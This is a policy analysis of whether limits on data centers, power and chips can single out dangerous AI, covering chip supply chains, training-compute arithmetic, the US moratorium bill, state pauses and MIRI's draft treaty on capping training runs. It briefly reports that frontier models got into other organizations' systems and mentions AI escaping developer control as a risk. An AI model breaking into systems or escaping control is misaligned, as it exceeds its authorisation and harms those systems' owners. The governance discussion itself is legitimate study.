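# Can limits on data centers, energy and chips separate dangerous AI from beneficial AI?

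## What AI runs on, and what a restriction has to tell apart

Modern AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialised chips that companies install in data centers by the hundreds of thousands. The chips, the buildings, the electricity and the machines that make the chips are physical, so a government can count, license or forbid them. It has much less control over code, which anyone can copy. Many proposals for making AI safer therefore target *compute*, or computing power, measured either as a stock of chips or as the number of operations they perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for this, which is that sellers can withhold compute, regulators can measure it, and outsiders can detect it because large installations draw a lot of power.

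Compute is general-purpose. The same chip can be used, without modification, to help train a frontier model (one at or near the highest current level of capability), answer a student's questions about the French Revolution, or predict the shape of a protein. A limit on chips, or on the power and buildings they need, affects all of this work alike unless the different uses can be told apart at some point in the supply chain.

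### The supply chain

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. It makes few of them, and its goal for 2026 is at least 60 standard machines, 36 percent more than the year before, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing*.

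China is trying to build its own EUV machines but is far behind ASML. A Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, recently showed a prototype of an EUV light source, one component of such a machine, and promised to commercialize it in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Even with older deep ultraviolet machines, Chinese toolmakers make about five a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

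This is the narrowest point in the chain. A restriction here would work slowly, because about 95 percent of the machines of all kinds that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. It would also be blunt, because the same machines print circuits for phones and laptops.

Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that its share is about 90 percent for the most advanced chips. But the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 11 percent of the wafers for those chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and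 other products.

Manufacturers make two other components almost exclusively for AI: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the chip at high speed, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. In 2025 the same four designers took over 90 percent of the world's HBM and between 80 and just over 90 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging, depending on which of Epoch AI's two estimates one uses. Three companies supply all the HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their rounded shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron. No Chinese firm appears in that table, though China's CXMT went from 4 to 10 percent of the wider memory market in a year. Restricting HBM would therefore be a better way than restricting wafers to slow AI while sparing the phone industry.

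Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, by Epoch AI's count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts high-end data center AI chips at less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, and infers that rules for these chips need not affect much outside AI. That seems right, but singling out these chips only separates AI from products such as cars and washing machines, not one kind of AI from another.

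Training a large model requires a cluster of many chips (over 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in a typical case from O'Gara and colleagues) that constantly exchange data at high speed. Nvidia also sells much of the network equipment for this, alongside Broadcom and others. Answering one user takes far fewer chips working together, so the network is the first place in the chain where a big training run and everyday use differ physically, although a cluster with fast links can do either job.

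The clusters sit in data centers, and here ownership is still fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. To add up chips of different kinds it converts them into *H100-equivalents*, using each chip's top rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to how chips perform in practice. Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and all Chinese companies together just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). (The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

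It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and access to permits could presumably locate more of the chips.

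Electricity is the least concentrated input. It has no dominant supplier comparable to ASML. Many local utilities, grid operators and regulators control the supply, and some developers generate their own power on site. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. But Ansari points out that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

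Finally, cloud rental means that the owner of a chip may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading *frontier developers* (companies that train frontier models), own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Competitors also rent to each other. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. According to Epoch AI, Google divides its own chips among its AI lab DeepMind, other internal work and outside cloud customers. A rule that applied to Google's data centers would therefore affect frontier training, a rival's chatbot and a hospital's image analysis. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

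The supply chain separates AI from non-AI uses, not dangerous AI from beneficial AI, and it has mostly done so by the time a chip leaves the packaging plant. After that, AI and non-AI uses mix again.

### Training, inference and the arithmetic

*Training* a model means running data through it to change its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. *Inference* means running the model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, without changing its parameters.

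Before the *final training run*, which produces the released model, researchers run a long series of experiments to try out designs and data. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and half to inference for its roughly one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final runs. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model generates attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Generating the attempts is inference, so an RL run includes a good deal of both training and inference.

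A rule of thumb gives the cost of each. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 FLOP. Training takes a second pass as well, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Hence:

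- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

(Tokens in the user's question cost about 2 per parameter too. And some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only that fraction counts.)

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in real training, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 17 days. That is a large run, but the largest known run listed by Epoch AI, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times as much.

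Once trained, the model uses 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes. A 500-token answer takes 5 × 10^14 FLOP, or about a second on one chip at the same rate. It takes 120 billion such answers to use as much compute as the training run did, but a service with a billion users who each get ten answers a day reaches that number in twelve days.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the company could have made them all work as one cluster, it could have trained our example model in about a day. So a limit that allows enough computing capacity to serve chatbots to a billion people also allows enough for very large training runs, unless something other than total capacity prevents them.

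### What counts as dangerous

So far "dangerous AI" has gone undefined, and people in this debate mean at least three different things by it.

Some people use "dangerous AI" to mean a model whose training run exceeds a certain size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26. Lawyers and researchers call such a number a *compute threshold*. The example model, at 6 × 10^25, is above the European threshold and below the American one. These thresholds use the size of the training run as a proxy for what the model can do. Ansari objects that the European rule simply assumes that its number separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones and will continue to do so.

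Others use "dangerous AI" to mean a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape its developer's control, however much it cost to train. These capabilities are the main worry for O'Gara and colleagues, who want governance to concentrate on frontier models because those increase the maximum harm an attacker could cause.

Others mean a harmful use of AI, such as a scam or a government's surveillance of a whole city. The model involved may be small, old and harmless in most people's hands.

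A restriction can be precise in one of these senses and useless in another. Suppose a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP were perfectly enforced. If danger means size, the ban makes no mistakes. If it means capability, the ban would stop an enormous weather model with no dangerous capabilities, and would allow a small model that had learned from a larger model's output how to design pathogens (a technique called *distillation*). The compute needed for a given dangerous capability may also fall over time, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, which would make the ban less accurate. If danger means harmful use, the ban does nothing to stop a scammer, who can use last year's model.

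A chatbot filter that refused every request for help with a weapon, and no other request, would be flawless if judged only by how people use the chatbot. But anyone who stole the model and removed the filter would still have the capability, and the filter wouldn't stop the model from causing harm that no user asked for. Rules that restrict capabilities can also block beneficial uses. The ability to find security holes in software helps the people who patch them as well as the people who break in, so a ban on models with that ability would deprive both groups of those models.

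This is why the claim that some limit is "targeted", or "indiscriminate", means very little until the speaker says what the target is.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Whatever its target, a restriction can fail by stopping harmless activity or by missing dangerous activity. Its *selectivity* is how well it avoids both errors. Both matter because either is easy to eliminate alone. Shutting every data center would stop all dangerous training runs in them, but it would also stop all their harmless work. Having no restriction would leave harmless uses such as students' chatbots untouched, but it would also miss all dangerous activity.

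Between these extremes, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A lower compute threshold, for example, misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. False accusations are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large computing sites are doing something forbidden, and that an inspector's test is wrong 5 percent of the time for both guilty and innocent sites. The test will catch nine or ten of the guilty sites, but it will also flag about 50 of the 990 innocent ones, so roughly five out of six accusations will be false. That may be tolerable if the penalty is a visit from an inspector, but probably not if it is a power cut.

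Technical analysis can't settle how many harmless projects a restriction should block to avoid missing one dangerous one. Someone who expects a single missed training run to end in catastrophe will accept many more idle data centers than someone who thinks of AI mainly as a source of medicines and cheap tutoring.

The debate is mainly between three approaches. The first is to limit data centers, their power and their chips. A bill in the US Congress, for example, would impose a moratorium on new data centers. The second is to let the build-out continue, but cap the largest training runs and monitor the places where they could happen. The third is to leave the hardware unrestricted and regulate models according to what they can do, and uses according to the harm they cause.

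## The case for limiting data centers and their power

The moratorium bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. They argue that AI is changing the country faster than Congress can write rules for it, so Congress should stop the industry's expansion until the rules exist. The pause is meant "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office.

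The harms they want to prevent vary widely. Ocasio-Cortez mentions surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. The U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with warnings from business leaders, many of them about jobs, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gotten into other organizations' systems, Sanders said the companies were "losing control of the technology they are developing", MeriTalk reported.

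Environmental groups support the bill for their own reasons. In *Congress*, a form letter to lawmakers, Food & Water Watch predicts that data centers' energy demand will triple by 2028 and asks for a halt until comprehensive regulations are in place. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede (2026) modelled the emissions from manufacturing and running AI servers. He estimated that AI data centers would use up the whole global carbon dioxide budget by 2040 in the worst growth scenario he tested, which assumes the most ambitious expansion goes ahead and is not a forecast.

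The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), which campaigns against endless economic growth, wants a Limits to AI Act that would go further than a pause. Kirsten Stade argues for the act in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). She cites both the risk that AI escapes human control and data centers' existing energy use, water use, air pollution and noise, and criticizes business and political leaders for putting growth ahead of human welfare. She notes that the largest data center of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Some now draw as much as 2 gigawatts, enough for 1.6 million homes, and Nvidia has announced plans for a data center 100 times the size of the 2010 site.

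### Why aim at buildings and electricity

Sites this large are hard to hide because they take up hundreds of acres. An inspector can see whether construction has stopped without reading any code.

Power is also scarce and slow to add. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that power shortages and other constraints are already delaying more projects than moratoria are. A government that wanted to slow the build-out would therefore be tightening an existing limit.

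Much of the law needed to limit data centers already exists. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that state and local lawmakers control permits, land use, water, power grids and tax incentives. A county can refuse a building permit without defining what makes an AI model dangerous.

Opponents say limits on data centers are far too crude. The economist Matt Hasan says in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

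But many supporters want a broad measure because they think the harms are broad. A new data center that raises a town's electric bills does so whether it is used to train a frontier model or to look for tumors in scans. The objection that a moratorium also blocks harmless computing therefore doesn't apply to concerns about bills, water and noise.

The argument is weaker for job losses, which depend on what employers do with models, including those that already exist, although a shortage of computing power would make the models more expensive to run. It is weakest for loss of control over AI, because that danger comes mainly from a few frontier developers that already have enough chips for very large training runs. Halting construction would slow them down, but it would also stop many sites that would never have trained a frontier model.

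### What the bill would stop

The bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center" from the day it became law. Existing data centers could keep running, with no limit on what they run.

The definition takes in all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. They count as an AI data center if they meet either of these tests:

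- **Use:** someone uses them for "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- **Hardware:** their rated capacity or peak load is over 20 megawatts, and they either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet of computers) or have cooling systems that bring liquid to individual components.

The bill covers inference because it includes the word "operation", so it applies to sites that only answer chatbot questions as well as to training sites. It doesn't define "at scale", so it is unclear how small a site would have to be to fall outside the first test. The bill has no exemption for inference, science, hospitals, universities or safety research.

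The hardware test covers owners who deny that they run AI or haven't decided whether to. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so two of them in a rack reach the limit. Racks of ordinary web servers usually draw much less and need only air cooling. The test is therefore a reasonable way to tell AI hardware from ordinary web hosting, but it can't tell AI from other heavy computing.

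El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, would meet the hardware test even if it never ran an AI model, because it draws about 30 megawatts and is liquid-cooled. The US government uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It could keep running because it already exists, but the laboratory could not upgrade it or build a successor of the same size. The government might argue that a federal laboratory is not an "entity", which the bill does not define, but that argument looks weak because a private contractor operates the laboratory.

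State moratoria would probably not apply to El Capitan, a federal supercomputer. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains that federal facilities are generally immune from state permitting unless Congress waives the immunity. A state university's supercomputer does not have this immunity.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly do so and that meet three sets of conditions:

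- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They also create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

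Only the first of these conditions deals with what AI systems can do, and it regulates models rather than buildings. So the bill is partly a way to force Congress to regulate models, by halting construction until it does. Preventing displacement altogether may be impossible, so some worry that the pause would never end. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

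The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work. The ban would cover any country, allies included, that lacks laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The sponsors say this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. Few countries, if any, have laws on product approval, wealth-sharing and local consent that would qualify, so the ban would at first cut off most of the world from US hardware for large-scale AI.

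Finally, the Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The reports wouldn't have to include how many chips a data center has or what the chips are doing, so an official worried about a dangerous training run would learn very little from them. The department could also hold inspections and issue subpoenas to check compliance.

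### What fits under 20 megawatts

Suppose a state copied only the 20-megawatt limit and a developer built just below it. How large a model could the developer train?

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. (Epoch AI's figures for the New Carlisle data center imply about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so 1.4 is slightly optimistic.) In training, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the earlier example, which is 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That gives:

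- chips: 20,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 14,000
- combined speed: 14,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- time for 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (5.6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.8 × 10^7 seconds, or about seven months

At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, it would take nearly eight months. Either way, a site just under the limit could complete a training run ten times the size of the EU's threshold within a year. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take about four months. A run as large as Grok 4's would take nearly three years, which is too slow to be practical. So a 20-megawatt limit would rule out the very largest training runs on H100s but still allow other large ones.

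A fixed power limit allows more computation as chips become more efficient. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips performs roughly two and a half times as many operations per second as its predecessor, the H100, at the same numerical precision, and uses about 40 to 70 percent more power. With Blackwell chips, a data center using the same 20 megawatts would perform 10^26 FLOP in four or five months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the power limit to maintain the same cap on computation.

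This makes the bill's ban on "upgrading" more important than it looks, because the bill leaves unclear whether the word covers replacing old chips with new ones. If it does, the computing power of existing sites stays about where it is. If it covers only the building and its power supply, a company could raise its computing power by half or more without drawing any more electricity.

Existing sites matter even more. The moratorium would leave New Carlisle running, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. At the same efficiency, the site could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days if it could work as a single cluster.

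### Power as a control point

Regulators can limit data centers' electricity separately from their construction. A large new site normally has to ask the local utility for a grid connection, and the utility may need to add substations or lines first. That gives regulators a chance to refuse before the site uses any power. One utility, AEP Ohio, had a moratorium on new data center connections until July 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*.

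Most bills in Congress about power address who pays for it, not how much of it AI gets. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make users of 100 megawatts or more pay for the grid upgrades they need. Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports the principle but objects to singling out data centers. A Senate Democrat then blocked the bill for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*.

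Such laws might even speed up AI development. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) reports that lawmakers are considering new costs and restrictions for data centers while also trying to build energy infrastructure faster. If companies can afford the costs, they may end up with more electricity than before.

A utility knows where a data center is, how much capacity it has requested and how much power it draws from hour to hour. The utility can also cut off that power. But it doesn't know how many chips are inside, who is renting them or what they are computing. (This report later discusses how well finer power measurements could distinguish training from inference.) It also can't shut down one tenant's training run without shutting down other software in the same building, such as a hospital's.

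On-site generation weakens even this control. A data center with its own gas turbines may need little or no power from the grid, so the utility's meter no longer shows its full consumption. But turbines need fuel and usually air permits, and neighbors notice them. Elon Musk's company xAI met strong opposition to the turbines at its Memphis data center, including a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights group.

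Protecting electricity customers conflicts here with controlling AI. The GRID Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own power source so that other customers don't bear the cost. This might well keep bills down, but it would also move the largest users of AI chips off the grid, so utilities could no longer refuse or disconnect them.

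In principle, a government could ration electricity by purpose. Stan (2026), in *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed*, reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor, has warned that AI will soon outgrow the available power and that governments may have to choose between uses such as healthcare and defense. Rationing by purpose would be more selective than a moratorium, but someone would still have to check that power granted for medicine was used for medicine, which can't be done by reading the electricity meter.

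### State and local pauses

By late July 2026, at least 15 states had considered a pause on data centers and at least 100 localities had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Legislators' attitudes have changed quickly. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that only 11 percent of the latest data center bills offered or increased incentives for developers, down from 32 percent in Bernard's review a year earlier.

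Brookings and the AI Now Institute describe measures that differ a great deal in size and length:

| Place | What it restricts | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | State environmental permits for data centers using at least 50 megawatts | Up to one year | Imposed by executive order |
| Maine | Permits for data centers | Until November 2027 | Passed, then vetoed |
| Groton, Connecticut | Data centers over 5,000 square feet | One year | Followed by a ban on those over 12,500 square feet |
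| Coweta County, Georgia | Data centers | 180 days | Adopted |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | New data center development | Six months from September 2025 | Adopted |

None of these limits depends on what the computers do. New York's is set in megawatts and Groton's in floor area, which makes sense if the concern is air, water and land. As a limit on training, New York's is looser than the federal bill's. A 50-megawatt cluster of H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in under three months. Maine's governor vetoed the state's bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support.

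Local moratoria are easy to pass, but developers can build in a neighboring town or state instead. A project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line to Mississippi, close enough to affect the same people's air and water. The AI Now Institute uses this case to argue for state and national moratoria. It also wants any federal law to leave states and towns free to set stricter rules.

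The federal bill has made little progress. Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and a matching bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), followed in June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists referral to committee as the last action on both. They will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

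Their chances should improve then, because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Two weeks later, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The House bill went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July, Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026) reported that the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, had threatened a national moratorium if his party won. But President Trump's administration wants more data centers, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

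A moratorium now has some Republican support too. In November, Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal one. He wants it to last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates won't rise, according to his spokesperson, quoted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants a pause in his state, with exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals.

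These politicians agree on stopping construction but not on the conditions for resuming it. Hawley's and Warnock's conditions have nothing to do with AI's capabilities. A quiet, clean data center that paid for its own electricity would satisfy both of them, even if its owner used it to train a dangerous model. Under Sanders's bill, a federal reviewer would have to approve that model before release, though not before training.

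### Does a pause replace oversight?

Brookings objects that moratoria provide time but don't by themselves produce rules. They may calm a community for a while, but they won't slow projects already under way across the country or reduce demand for computing power. Brookings prefers disclosure by developers, enforceable protection for electricity customers, and agreements on what a community gets for hosting a data center. It accepts that a pause can help if officials use it to gather information and consult residents, but it is warier of long-term bans, which it thinks could damage the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly.

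Supporters reply that the pause is meant to allow for oversight. "A moratorium will give us time," Sanders said, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. The AI Now Institute recommends that local pauses last at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to take part. Its *Protect Constituents from AI Harms* argues that regulating AI and regulating data centers are closely linked.

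This answer is good for the federal bill, which would halt even half-built projects and make the end of the halt depend on new laws. It is weaker for a county that only stops issuing permits for six months. New York falls between the two. Its order requires the state's environmental agency to identify possible regulations during the pause, but those would cover how data centers operate, not which models they train.

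The supporters' better argument is about bargaining power. Congress has had years to regulate AI and has done little, and companies that can keep building have little reason to want that to change. Under a halt, further delay would hurt them. It would also hurt everyone else waiting for new computing power, including people working on AI safety, and the developers with the most chips already installed could probably wait the longest.

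## The case for capping large training runs and allowing the rest

A halt to construction still lets the owners of existing data centers train whatever they like. The second approach lets data centers run, and even multiply, but restricts what their chips do. Its supporters reason that a chatbot answering questions doesn't make AI more capable, whereas a large training run may produce a model with abilities nobody has seen before. A rule that stopped the training run but allowed the chatbot would be far more selective than a moratorium.

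The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, or AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Learning how might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The drafters admit that neither government was worried enough to sign such a treaty in 2025.

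*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, explains why the plan limits training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to watch the places that could train it, but afterward they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

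This argument assumes that no dangerous model exists yet. The draft lets people keep using today's models because Scher and colleagues judged, in August 2025, that those models didn't obviously pose this kind of danger. Barnett makes the same assumption a year later, but he also counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a dangerous successor. Models become harder to call safe in that sense as they do more AI research themselves.

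### What the draft would ban

The draft treats a training run according to its total FLOP:

- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.
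- Above 10^24, the run is illegal.

The upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, is low. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens would fall just under it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Grok 4 used 500 times the limit.

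Many models that predate the agreement are public, so nobody can stop people from using them. The draft agreement instead limits how much anyone can change them, by capping further training at 10^23 FLOP, 2.5 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

In a post explaining these numbers, MIRI's team says it would rather limit capabilities, but a developer only learns what a model can do after training it, which may be too late. FLOP can be estimated in advance. The team concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take, but it compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the sensible response is to brake.

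This argument is more persuasive the more likely one thinks the cliff is. For someone who doubts it, the ban rules out every harmless model above 10^24 FLOP to avoid a danger that may be far off. The draft softens this by letting the technical body exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the limit. Developers of the enormous weather model from the earlier example could presumably apply. But then officials judging applications, not the compute limit, would separate safe uses from dangerous ones, and either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

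### Sixteen chips

To enforce the limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Someone with 30 chips in an office might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

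The earlier figure for an H100's speed in real training, about 40 percent of its 16-bit maximum, shows what an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could do:

- combined speed: 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- time for 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days
- time for 10^24 FLOP: a hundred times as long, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. Their figures better describe what a determined cheater could do. Even so, two years is a long time to keep a secret training run going, and the model would be out of date by the end.

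A site like New Carlisle is at the other extreme. If its 700,000 H100-equivalents worked as one cluster, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour. A data center that legally serves chatbots all year could therefore break the ban at any time with about an hour of computing. Enforcing the FLOP limit there would require constant monitoring of what the chips are doing.

The draft relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access, helped by cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. There is dispute over how well such measurements can distinguish training from inference. If the technical body can't be confident that a site is obeying the rules, the owner has to switch off the chips. The plan therefore spares chatbots only if monitoring works. If monitoring fails, the plan would shut down much more than the moratorium bill, which leaves existing sites alone.

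Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying the chips. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity, which would give others time to react. The researchers decided against destroying the chips because they think monitoring can work and want to keep the benefits of existing models.

New chips would also remain legal, though the coalition would track each one from the factory to a declared site and could cap annual production. Countries outside the agreement would get almost no new chips, to encourage them to join. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers.

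### Why the limits extend to research

A cap on computing power leaves open the other route to more capable models, which is to use the same computing power better. The draft therefore bans or controls research that would:

- make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- let developers spread a training run over many small sites
- improve the manufacture of AI chips
- make AI chips faster or more efficient

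Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but think the cap would fail without one, partly because training methods keep improving. By an older estimate they use, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The clusters that inspectors have to look for would shrink at the same rate, eventually to the size of home computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like that after the agreement took effect might leave inspectors no time to respond. A completely different approach to AI might also need so little computing power that a cap on FLOP wouldn't restrict it.

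*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting computing power may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers have to run experiments to develop and test new algorithms. The cap itself might therefore slow some of this progress, but only for innovations that take a lot of computing power to develop.

The research ban is selective in a different way from the cap. The draft permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. In practice the boundary would be hard to draw, because a better training method developed for proteins may also work for language. The ban on more efficient chips would also block improvements that let existing services use less electricity.

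Verifying that nobody does the forbidden research requires monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers, one paper examines more than 20 ways to verify research restrictions, including reviews of training code, and identifies whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce.

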